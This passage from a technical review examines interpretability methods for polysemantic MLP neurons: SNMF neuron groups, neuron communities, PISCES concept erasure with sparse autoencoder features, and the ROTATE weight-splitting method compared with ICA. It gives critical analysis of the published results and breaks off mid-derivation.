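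Steering also provides only limited evidence that inputs and outputs agree. The researchers described early-layer directions from the text that activated them, but described later-layer directions from the top and bottom tokens of their vocabulary projections. Successful steering in a later layer therefore shows that the direction has the effect its projection suggests, but not that this effect matches the inputs that activate the group.

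The 1% limit on group size seems to help with steering. When the researchers kept 10% of neurons instead, the average score fell in every layer, including from 0.45 to 0.34 in layer 23. The effect on detection was less clear. The 10% setting scored slightly higher in four of the six layers, but the differences were small compared with the variation between groups.

### Neurons that related groups share

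Shafran and colleagues also fitted SNMF to sentences about dates and times. The neuron groups for the days of the week shared many neurons with one another but few with randomly chosen groups. Each day also had some neurons of its own, and Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other days.

To find out what these neurons do, the researchers amplified them in GPT-2 Large and measured how the logits of the seven day names changed:

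| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the Monday group | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Only in the Tuesday group | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in the Wednesday group | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Only in the Thursday group | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only in the Friday group | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only in the Saturday group | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
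| Only in the Sunday group | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| In all seven groups | +4.7 to +6.0 | not applicable |

The shared neurons promote all the days of the week, while the others mostly promote one day and suppress the rest. Tuesday's neurons work almost entirely by suppressing the other days. This is a clear example of neurons combining to form a concept, though it covers only one family of words in a model without gated MLPs.

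The researchers then looked for similar hierarchies in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They factorised the activations into 500 groups, then factorised those into 200 broader ones. In Llama, the broader groups also promoted 46% of the tokens that their narrower groups promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated groups. The figures for Gemma were 37% and 0%. Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP and not an artefact of the method. But the second factorisation fits the broader groups to the neuron weights of the narrower ones, so related groups should share some effects even if the hierarchy is an artefact, and comparing them with unrelated groups doesn't rule out that explanation.

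### What the groups say about one neuron

SNMF explains a neuron by listing the groups to which it belongs. Its activation at token t is approximately

aⱼ ≈ Σᵢ zⱼᵢ yᵢₜ

where zⱼᵢ is its weight in group i and yᵢₜ is the strength of that group. A polysemantic neuron is then one that belongs to several unrelated groups. Its single out vector cannot distinguish between them, so the other members of each group must do so, as the day-specific neurons in GPT-2 Large do for the days of the week.

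However, the experiments tested the groups and did not measure how much of any one neuron's activity they explain. With the settings used, they probably explain little of it. If each group contains 1% of a layer's neurons and there are 100 groups, the average neuron belongs to one group. Since some neurons belong to several, others must belong to none. With 400 groups, the average rises to four, which is still few for a neuron with many unrelated uses.

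### Dependence on the text and the number of groups

Any method that learns from activations can find only what its text sample contains. If a neuron responds to Korean and the sample has no Korean, no group will explain that response. If two concepts always occur together in the sample, their neurons will fire together and may end up in one group, even if the model processes the concepts separately.

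Bricken and colleagues tested whether their SAE features reflected the model or only its training text. They shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and they could not make much sense of the rest. The trained model's weights therefore added structure that was not in the text alone. They also point out that the SAE is trained without the output weights, so a feature with a sensible effect on the model's predictions is separate evidence that the feature is real. The same argument applies to SNMF, which is fitted without the out vectors.

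A larger sample would help, but SNMF has to store a strength for every group at every token. *DUNE*, a 2026 paper on separating the concepts in polysemantic neurons, used a version of SNMF as a baseline and limited the fit to 400,000 tokens so that these strengths would fit in GPU memory. This is far more text than 200 sentences but a tiny fraction of the 8 billion examples that Bricken and colleagues used. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small tests but notes few systematic comparisons at large scale.

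The number of directions learned also affects how specific each one is. When Bricken and colleagues increased their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 features, a base64 feature split into three. One fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encoded ordinary text. They suspect that there is an ideal set of very specific features, which smaller dictionaries merge into broader ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects how models build specific concepts from shared neurons. On either view, a broad direction and a narrow one can both be accurate, and there may be no single correct number of concepts for a neuron.

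Using more groups in SNMF generally improved detection scores but worsened them in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the number of groups, k, may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. They did not test whether the method scales to thousands of groups. They also note that different random starting values can lead to different solutions, so a neuron's list of groups may vary between runs on the same text.

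### Grouping neurons by their effect on predictions

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) group neurons by their influence on the model's predictions, because two neurons can fire together without helping to produce the same prediction. For each of about 10 million prompts, they estimate how much each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affects the predicted token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that token's log probability. They keep the five most influential neurons in each layer and connect pairs that appear together more often than expected by chance. An algorithm then divides this network into "communities", which can span several layers.

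One community makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, in six different layers, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured changes in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. These layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the six and removed all the rest except four that are influential on most kinds of text, the median divergence was only 0.053.

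Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage because their contributions are redundant. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time could therefore conclude that none of them matters.

Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contribution of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or communities the search did not find.

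## Splitting neuron weights with sparse autoencoder features

An SAE can split the weights of a single neuron directly, whereas groups of co-active neurons reveal little about what is mixed together in those weights. Researchers train SAEs on activations, but the encoder accepts any vector of the right length, including a neuron's out vector. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called PISCES, which aims to remove a model's knowledge of one concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, and keep everything else.

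### How PISCES edits a neuron

PISCES uses public SAEs that other researchers trained on the outputs of every MLP layer. Each feature f has an encoder vector e_f and a decoder vector d_f. The first step is to compute a score for every feature on every out vector:

s_f(i) = e_f · outᵢ

A high score suggests that the out vector of neuron i contains the feature. The sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its score, approximates the out vector.

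The second step is to find the target concept's features. The researchers rank the words of the concept's Wikipedia article by how distinctive they are, pick two to five by hand and add similar tokens automatically. For Greek culture, they started with "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and their final list included "Athenian" and the German "Griechenland". They then project each feature's decoder vector onto the vocabulary and keep the feature if enough of its extreme tokens are on the list. A person discards features that mix in other concepts, such as one that promoted "Italians" and "Egyptians" as well as "Greece". The researchers also drop features whose removal clearly damages general knowledge. In Gemma-2-2B, this left between 4 features (for ancient Rome) and 17 (for guns).

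The third step is to edit the neurons in which these features are strong. Let M_f be the highest score that feature f has on any out vector. PISCES edits neuron i if s_f(i) is at least τ · M_f, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. It replaces the score with

−μ · M_f

and rebuilds the out vector from the new list of scores. The rebuilt vector permanently replaces the old one in the model.

Suppose that a golf feature's highest score is 4, τ is 0.5 and μ is 10. An out vector with a score of 3 passes the threshold of 2, so PISCES changes its score to −40. A score of zero would have removed golf from the vector, but the negative score makes the neuron suppress golf. Even the smallest μ that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried, 4, makes an edited neuron suppress the concept four times as strongly as the top-scoring neuron originally promoted it.

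Negative activations reverse the effect of an edit. PISCES therefore runs text about the concept through the model, records whether each neuron's activation is mostly positive or mostly negative, and reverses the sign of the edit if it is mostly negative. A neuron with a positive golf score and negative activations on golf text was already suppressing golf, and the edit makes it do so more strongly. A neuron that promotes golf by subtracting an out vector that points away from golf has a negative golf score, so it falls below the threshold. PISCES can select it only if the SAE also has a feature that points away from golf.

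### Can a dictionary of activations describe weights?

The main argument for the method is that an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its out vectors. Ignoring constant terms and normalisation, it follows that

e_f · MLP(x) = Σ aᵢ (e_f · outᵢ) = Σ aᵢ s_f(i)

The score s_f(i) is therefore exactly what one unit of neuron i's activation contributes to the encoder's reading of feature f, even though the SAE's training data contained no isolated out vectors. A high score does not mean that the neuron matters for the feature in practice, because the score leaves out the activation aᵢ. A neuron that rarely fires but has a long out vector can score higher than one that fires strongly whenever the text mentions golf but has a short out vector.

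The equation also justifies only the scores and not the rebuilding. If ε is the part of an out vector that the SAE fails to reproduce, the edited vector is

new outᵢ = outᵢ − ε + Σ (new score − old score) d_f

where the sum runs over the edited features. The neuron loses ε as well as the concept, whatever ε contained. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edit only the highest-scoring neurons partly for this reason, since small errors in many neurons can add up and damage unrelated abilities. Subtracting the concept's features from the original vector would avoid the problem. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, do this in a later method for editing token embeddings.

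The case against using SAEs in this way comes largely from work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Like out vectors, steering vectors have the right number of dimensions for an SAE but are not typical activations. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) passed two vectors through a public SAE, one that makes Gemma-2-2B more or less willing to accept correction and one made only of zeros. The results were almost identical. The strongest feature had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros, and the second strongest had 36.3 and 35.9. The steering vector was so short compared with normal activations that the encoder's bias, a constant it adds to each feature, determined most of the result.

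Making the vector longer did not solve this. Normal activations contain components that are present whatever the text is, and the bias cancels them. Mayne and colleagues computed their steering vector by subtracting one set of activations from another, which removed these components, so the bias had nothing to cancel however long the vector was.

They also found that an SAE can misrepresent a steering vector that points away from a feature, because an SAE allows only positive feature activations. In their example, the vector pointed away from a feature that was active mainly on prompts with the unwanted behaviour. The SAE gave that feature an activation of zero and instead activated an unrelated feature pointing in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82), so the list of active features would have misled a reader.

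These problems apply only partly to PISCES. Gur-Arieh and colleagues define their decomposition as multiplication by the encoder matrix, without the bias or the nonlinear function that normally follows. Taken literally, this gives a vector of zeros a score of zero on every feature, and doubling an out vector doubles its scores. But the nonlinear function also makes an SAE sparse. Without it, almost every feature has some small score on every out vector, and the SAE was not trained to reconstruct anything from such scores. The decomposition is therefore better for testing a few chosen features than for listing everything a neuron writes.

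An SAE can reconstruct weights well and still lack usable features for many concepts. Suslik and colleagues took a public SAE trained on activations from Gemma's residual stream and applied it to another set of weights, the token embeddings. It reproduced 74% of their variance, which they considered healthy, but yielded usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, the SAE's features concerned magic and witchcraft in general, while a matrix factorisation of the embeddings found a feature for names such as "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore". SAEs trained on the embeddings themselves were also much worse than the factorisation at erasing concepts, so the mismatch between activations and weights is not the whole explanation. The small number of embeddings available for training probably matters too.

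### Erasing eleven concepts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven concepts were ancient Rome, baseball, cannabis, Greek culture, gambling, golf, guns, Harry Potter, pornography, the Republic of Ireland and uranium. For each concept, the edited model answered 50 open-ended questions about it and another set about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. It also took MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

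The researchers then fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept to test whether the knowledge was gone. They had filtered out of this text any sentences that might answer the test questions, so if the model could answer them again, that would suggest the answers were still in the model.

They compared PISCES with four other methods. MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts in the weights, ELM trains a small add-on to the weights, and RMU fine-tunes the model to scramble its internal representation of the concept. For every concept, they chose from 100 settings for each method. All figures below are percentages of the unedited model's score.

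| Model and method | Target concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | MMLU | Target concept after fine-tuning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
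| Llama, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

The headline figure of 7.7% means that Llama kept 7.7% of its original accuracy, not that it answered 7.7% of the questions correctly. On this measure, PISCES is level with the best alternative for each model, since they differ by less than one point, well within the margins of error. On similar topics, PISCES scores about 30 points higher than ELM on Gemma but less than one point higher than RMU on Llama.

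Resistance to fine-tuning is the clearest gain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report an improvement of up to 41% in the abstract of the November 2025 conference version, but up to 38% in the preprint they revised in October. The table above comes from the preprint, and its largest gap is the 38 points between PISCES and ELM on Llama. The figures for accuracy (7.7%) and for specificity, meaning how well the model keeps its other knowledge (up to 31%), are the same in both versions. Even with PISCES, Llama recovered from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original accuracy, so much of the knowledge had survived the edit or was easy to rebuild.

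Erasure varied widely between concepts. Gemma kept 2.7% of its accuracy on ancient Rome and 3.8% on golf, but 37% on uranium and 40% on pornography. PISCES can remove only what the SAE has learned as a feature, and when the researchers rated the selected features, none of those for uranium or pornography matched the target concept exactly. The uranium features, for example, were about nuclear matters more broadly. Across the eleven concepts, better-matched features were associated with more complete erasure (a correlation of −0.72 with remaining accuracy), although this depends heavily on uranium and pornography.

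### Suppressing words or removing knowledge

Some of the edited Gemma's answers suggest that it still knew about the concept but had trouble writing about it. When asked which area of a golf course contains the cup, it replied that the area on a pool table where the ball must be sunk is the "pocket". When asked about the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, it named a compound in "raw (unprocessed) cannibal". Such errors are expected from edits that push strongly against a concept's vocabulary.

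Suslik and colleagues, including two PISCES researchers, tested this possibility in 2026 with multiple-choice questions, because a model that cannot write "Dublin" may still be able to choose it from four options. They used eight concepts and chose the settings for each method that gave the best multiple-choice results. They also tested CRISP, a method from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues that fine-tunes the model so that the concept's SAE features stay inactive on text about the concept. CRISP applies the SAE only to activations, which are what the SAE was trained on. These figures are raw percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25% on multiple choice.

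| Model and method | Target, open questions | Target, multiple choice | Similar topics, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unedited | 62.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 6.5 | 60.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma, RMU | 8.2 | 43.2 | 36.2 |
| Gemma, CRISP | 2.5 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| Llama, unedited | 74.5 | 86.2 | 78.5 |
| Llama, PISCES | 5.3 | 51.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama, RMU | 4.8 | 25.2 | 39.5 |
| Llama, CRISP | 5.5 | 38.3 | 34.2 |

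PISCES almost eliminated correct answers to open questions, but both models still chose the right answer to multiple-choice questions more than half the time. It also reduced accuracy on similar topics much more than in the original experiments, probably because the settings were stronger. With settings chosen for open questions instead, accuracy on similar topics was 60% for Gemma and 65% for Llama, but multiple-choice accuracy on the target topic rose to 67% and 76%.

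### What successful editing proves

Editing the selected features stopped the model from discussing golf while leaving most of its other knowledge intact. This is causal evidence that the features are connected to what the neurons output. The success of the edits also depended on how well the features matched the concept.

But adding a strong push against golf could work even in a neuron that originally had little to do with golf. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not report a comparison that adds the same push to randomly chosen neurons, which would help separate the two explanations. They also do not compare PISCES with removing the selected neurons entirely. Splitting the weights may be unnecessary for neurons like the concept vectors described earlier, since Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, erased knowledge by removing those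 vectors whole.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about inputs. PISCES leaves the gate and in vectors unchanged, so an edited neuron still fires on everything that activated it before. The only information the method uses about a neuron's firing is the usual sign of its activation on text about the concept. If a neuron with a golf component also fires on legal contracts, the edited neuron will make golf words less likely there too. This would hardly affect the text, because golf words were already unlikely in a contract. Good scores on other topics therefore do not show that the neuron fires mainly for golf.

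Suslik and colleagues used a separate method, based on SNMF, to remove concept directions from both the input and output weights of MLP layers. Removing them from the input weights alone tended to erase more than removing them from the output weights alone, which suggests that the input side matters for erasure.

Extending the SAE approach to inputs needs a different justification, because a model never adds its gate vectors to the residual stream. If an SAE for the residual stream approximates x as b + Σ s_f d_f, where s_f is now the activity of feature f in x, then

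gate · x ≈ gate · b + Σ s_f (gate · d_f)

A feature's effect on the gate therefore depends on its decoder vector, and the formula is only as accurate as the SAE's reconstruction of x. Avrahamy and colleagues instead match gate vectors with encoder vectors when they adapt the PISCES procedure as a baseline for ROTATE. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) bases how it splits weights on activations from the start.

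## The ROTATE method for splitting a neuron's weights

ROTATE (Rotation-Optimized Token Alignment in weighT spacE), which Avrahamy and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses only a neuron's weight vector and the model's unembedding matrix. It searches near the weight vector for vocabulary channels, which are directions with high vocabulary kurtosis. It needs no text or SAE, whereas an SAE can split a weight vector only into features that it learned from activations.

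ROTATE splits each of a neuron's gate, in and out vectors into channels separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gate vector of neuron 496 in layer 18 has one channel for "instructions" and "directions", another for "accept" and "acceptance", and another for "charge" and "fee". The channels of its out vector include "follow", "orders" and "obedience". Other neurons are less tidy. Neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it has gate channels for riding, platforms and schools, while one channel of its in vector is for variants of the letters "gl", a spelling pattern rather than a concept.

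### Searching for one channel

Let w be the weight vector, U the unembedding matrix and v a candidate channel. The vocabulary projection of v is vU, which has one logit per token. ROTATE looks for the v that minimises

L(v) = −λ · log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so raising kurtosis from 9 to 99 counts as much as raising it from 99 to 999. The rest of the formula is the cosine distance between v and w, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The constant λ sets the weight of kurtosis relative to closeness to w. The length of v affects neither term, so only its direction matters.

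ROTATE does not adjust v directly. It draws a random vector h and reflects w in the plane perpendicular to h:

v = w − 2 (w · h / ‖h‖²) h

This operation, a Householder reflection, reverses the part of w that lies along h and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if w is (0.8, 0.6) and h is (−0.2, 0.6), then w · h is 0.2 and ‖h‖² is 0.4, so v = w − h = (1, 0). A standard optimiser, AdamW, then changes h in small steps to reduce the loss. It stops after 3,000 steps, or earlier if the loss has almost stopped changing.

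The search starts very close to the original vector w. A random h in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so the first reflection hardly changes w. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine between w and its first reflection is about 0.999.

A reflection is not strictly a rotation, but two reflections in a row make one. Avrahamy and colleagues tried using two and got almost identical results. This is expected, because a single reflection can already turn w into any other vector of the same length, by setting h to w − v. The reflection therefore doesn't limit how far a channel can move from the neuron's weights, and only the cosine term does.

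### A toy case with 1,000 tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and a weight vector of length 1 gives the first token a logit of 0.8, the second 0.6 and the rest zero. If the vectors of the first two tokens also have length 1 and are perpendicular, turning the weight vector fully towards the first token changes the two tokens' logits to 1 and 0.

The original logits have a mean of 0.0014 and a variance of 0.000998. The average fourth power of their distance from the mean is 0.000535. Their kurtosis is therefore 0.000535 / 0.000998² − 3, or about 534, and it rises to about 995 after the full turn.

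The full turn lowers the cosine with the original vector by 0.2, to 0.8, and raises the logarithm in the first term by 0.62, from 6.28 to 6.90. With λ = 0.5, the first term increases by 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, which is more than the 0.2 lost, so the full turn is better than not moving. With λ = 0.3, the first term increases by only 0.19, so the full turn is slightly worse than not moving.

But a full turn is not the best choice for either value of λ. Towards the end of the turn, kurtosis hardly changes any more, while every further degree still adds to the cosine distance. The lowest loss is always at a partial turn:

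| λ | Change in loss after a full turn | Logits at the best turn | Kurtosis at the best turn | Cosine with w at the best turn | Change in loss at the best turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.14 | 0.88 and 0.48 | about 640 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | +0.01 | 0.95 and 0.30 | about 830 | 0.94 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.98 and 0.21 | about 910 | 0.91 | −0.17 |

Even the best channel therefore keeps some of the second token. The cosine term stops ROTATE from moving to an unrelated direction, but it also prevents a complete separation.

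### Finding more channels

A neuron may mix many concepts, so ROTATE repeats the search up to 50 times for each weight vector. After each round, it masks the tokens whose logits in the new channel are more than k standard deviations from the mean, setting their logits to zero when it computes kurtosis in later rounds. It then restarts from the original w with a new random h. It stops early if the remaining kurtosis is below a threshold.

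Avrahamy and colleagues chose a fixed limit of 50 rounds because they did not try to estimate how polysemantic each neuron is. The number of channels therefore doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron has.

ROTATE also masks a list of known glitch tokens before the first round, so that their extreme logits do not attract the search.

Masking excludes tokens from the loss but doesn't remove them from the channel. Suppose the first round in the toy case masks only the first token. The remaining logits are 0.6 for the second token and zero for everything else. Their kurtosis is already 995, because kurtosis doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Rotating the vector can't raise it further, so the cosine term keeps the vector where it is. The second channel is therefore the original weight vector, in which the first token still has the highest logit.

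With the thresholds that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the first round would usually mask both tokens, so the second token would never get its own channel. The standard deviation is tiny here because 998 of the logits are zero. In a real vocabulary the other logits vary much more, so fewer tokens cross the threshold. The value of k still matters in practice, since a low threshold can mask tokens that belong to a concept ROTATE has not yet found.

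The usual alternative to masking is to subtract each channel from the weight vector before looking for the next one. In the toy case with λ = 0.3, this would leave logits of about −0.10 for the first token and 0.32 for the second, so the next round would start from a vector that mainly represents the second token. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the two methods on real gate and out vectors, and the channels found by masking always reconstructed the original vector better.

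They suggest that subtraction permanently damages the structure that remains. This could happen if concepts overlap. Suppose a weight vector is the sum of two vectors of length 1, a and b, that are 60 degrees apart. Subtracting its component along a also removes part of b. The remainder points 30 degrees away from b, so a later round would start from a distorted version of b.

### Reconstruction, stability and cost

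Avrahamy and colleagues judged most design choices by how well the channels rebuild the original vector. If ŵ is the vector rebuilt from the channels, then

explained norm = 1 − ‖w − ŵ‖ / ‖w‖

One experiment ran 20 rounds of ROTATE, with and without masking, on 50 gate vectors from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. The mean explained norm was 0.78 with masking and 0.19 without it. A value of 0.78 leaves an error with 22% of the original vector's length, or about 5% of its squared length. Without masking, different runs kept finding much the same direction. The directions shared about 15 of their top 20 tokens on average, even though each run started from a different random h.

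The test shows that ROTATE needs some way to avoid repeating itself. It doesn't show that the channels are meaningful, because the unsplit weight vector would have a perfect explained norm of 1.

To choose λ, k and the optimiser's learning rate, the researchers balanced explained norm against a second score, orthogonality. This is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between pairs of channels, so it is high if the channels are distinct. They tested all combinations of a few values on 100 neurons from each layer, none of which they used in the main experiments. The best result for each λ was:

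| λ | k | Learning rate | Explained norm | Orthogonality | Harmonic mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.663 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.749 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.0008 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.731 |

As in the toy case, a larger λ lets channels move further from w, which makes them more distinct but worse at rebuilding it. The two best settings, 0.3 and 0.5, perform similarly, so the choice between them depends on giving both scores equal weight.

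The channels are stable from run to run. The researchers ran ROTATE with four random seeds on 50 gate vectors from the same layer of Gemma, then matched the most similar channels between each pair of runs. Matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Their lists of top tokens had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.8, so about 89% of the tokens in each list were shared. The runs often found the channels in a different order.

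This rules out that the channels are accidents of the starting point. But the loss depends on both the neuron and the unembedding matrix, which is the same in every run. If the search tended to find groups of similar tokens that have little to do with the neuron, it could find the same groups each time. Comparing channels from different neurons would help show whether the channels reflect the neuron or the matrix.

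Avrahamy and colleagues report that splitting every neuron in a layer on one Nvidia H100 GPU takes 3.8 hours for Gemma-2-2B-it, which has 9,216 neurons per layer, and 6.7 hours for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 14,336. At that rate, all 32 layers of Llama would take a little over 200 GPU-hours. They also report that one round on 5,000 neurons takes 11 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with these totals. Fifty such rounds would take more than nine hours, and a layer of Gemma has almost twice as many neurons. Rounds that end early may account for some of the difference.

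By either figure, ROTATE takes little compute compared with training SAEs for a whole model. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs, took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Each SAE needed between 4 and 16 billion tokens of training text. ROTATE also treats every neuron independently, so a researcher interested in only 100 neurons can split just those, which takes less than half an hour per layer.

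### How close are the channels to the original vector?

The cosine term should keep channels near w, but it is unclear how near they end up. Avrahamy and colleagues define one measure as the cosine between w and each new channel, and report that it passes 0.9 within about ten rounds. In the comparison with subtraction, they define the same measure as the cosine between w and the vector rebuilt from all the channels. In the masking test, the average is 0.88 with masking and 0.42 without, and they describe these as per-channel values.

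The values near 0.9 cannot be typical of individual channels if the channels are as distinct as the orthogonality scores suggest. Suppose that n channels of length 1 have an average cosine of c with w and an average cosine of p with one another. Their sum extends a distance of nc in the direction of w, so its length is at least nc. Its squared length is n + n(n − 1)p. Therefore

c² ≤ (1 + (n − 1)p) / n

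An orthogonality score of 0.78 means p is at most 0.22, so with 50 channels c is at most about 0.49. Conversely, if 20 channels had an average cosine of 0.88 with w, their average cosine with one another would have to be at least 0.76. The scores come from different samples of neurons, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The high values make more sense as cosines between w and the rebuilt vector.

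The formula for the rebuilt vector has a similar problem. Avrahamy and colleagues write it as

ŵ = Σ (w · vᵢ) vᵢ

This works if the channels have length 1 and are perpendicular. If they overlap, the formula counts the shared part more than once. Without masking, the search should produce something close to 20 copies of a single direction whose cosine with w is 0.42. For 20 exact copies, the formula would give an error eight times as long as w and an explained norm of about −7, not 0.19. The published figures must therefore come from a different calculation, perhaps one that finds the best combination of the channels.

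Explained norm approaches 1 after 50 rounds in one test, but it is only 0.72 for the best settings in the table above. Comparisons between versions of the method are probably still sound if each one calculated explained norm the same way. The absolute values are less reliable, and they don't show how much of any single channel comes from the neuron.

### Comparison with independent component analysis

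ROTATE closely resembles an older technique, independent component analysis (ICA). *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with the example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices. ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone by looking for combinations of the two recordings whose values are as far from a Gaussian distribution as possible. This works because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves.

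Kurtosis is the classical way to measure the distance from a Gaussian. If two independent signals both have kurtosis K and a variance of 1, and one mixes them with weights z₁ and z₂ whose squares add up to 1, then the mixture has kurtosis

(z₁⁴ + z₂⁴) K

This is highest when one weight is zero, so that the mixture contains only one signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, it is 0.54K. The toy case has nearly the same ratio, since 534 is about 54% of 995.

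According to Avrahamy and colleagues, the main difference between ICA and ROTATE is that ICA measures kurtosis across many observations, such as successive time points in a recording, while ROTATE takes a single weight vector and measures kurtosis across the vocabulary. ROTATE therefore needs no data.

The tokens can also be treated as the observations. Each entry of vU gives how far one token's vector in the unembedding matrix extends along v, so maximising kurtosis means searching for directions in which the token vectors have an unusual distribution. Hyvärinen and Oja call this kind of search projection pursuit, which does not assume that the data came from independent sources. On this view, the neuron affects the result only through the starting point and the cosine term.

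The cosine term in ROTATE's loss fixes the sign of each channel, which ICA cannot do for its components because reversing a signal doesn't change how far it is from Gaussian. A channel and its opposite have the same kurtosis but different cosines with w, so the loss favours the one that points the same way as the neuron's weights.

The methods also differ in how many directions they return. Standard ICA gives at most one component per dimension, or 2,304 for the residual stream at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. ROTATE can return 50 channels for each of a neuron's three weight vectors, or about 1.4 million across the layer's 9,216 neurons. Many of these are probably near-duplicates from different neurons.

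Hyvärinen and Oja warn that kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers, including erroneous ones. Glitch tokens cause this problem. ROTATE's loss takes the logarithm of kurtosis, but this does not solve the problem because the direction with the higher kurtosis still gets the larger reward. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend replacing the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, such as log cosh.

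Liu and Han follow this advice when they apply ICA to a million activations from each layer of three language models. They also rescale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so that unusually long ones can't dominate. In GPT-2 Small, rescaling increased the number of layers on which ICA converged from 2 to 8 out of 12. A similar rescaling of token vectors might make ROTATE less dependent on a list of known glitch tokens.

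Liu and Han's results also give some independent support for searching for non-Gaussian directions. The features of public SAEs were much less Gaussian than random directions, even though the SAEs weren't trained for this. They found that the least Gaussian directions tended to need less surrounding text before they became active, which makes them easier to explain. But a method that favours such directions could miss concepts that depend on a long passage. These results concern distributions across text, and kurtosis across the vocabulary may behave differently.

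Avrahamy and colleagues tested ICA as an alternative to ROTATE. For 20 neurons in each of two Gemma layers, they applied FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, to the vectors of the tokens most and least similar to w. The components it found overlapped with a few of ROTATE's channels but missed most of them, and did no better than chance in behavioural tests. This suggests that keeping the search close to the neuron's own weights helps. But FastICA used only a selection of tokens, so the test does not isolate the effect of the cosine term.

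### Do the channels' tokens come from the neuron?

In a test on 20 gate vectors from Gemma-2-2B-it, ten each from layers 4 and 18, Avrahamy and colleagues found that most of the channels' top tokens were not top tokens of the original vector w. They ran the test because a channel that stays close to w might just repeat w's top tokens in a different order. For every channel, they looked up where its top 50 tokens ranked in the projection of w. Of these tokens, 97.1% ranked outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000.

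The channels are clearly not reorderings of the original list. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that a direct projection of w never does. But random tokens would give a similar result, since about 99.9% of them would fall outside the top 200 and their median rank would be about 128,000. A channel's typical top token therefore has an average score on the neuron's own weight vector, so it may have little to do with the neuron.

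The geometry makes this doubt more specific. If w and v have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, then

v = cos θ · w + sin θ · u

where u is a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to w. A token with vector e has the following logit in the channel:

v · e = cos θ (w · e) + sin θ (u · e)

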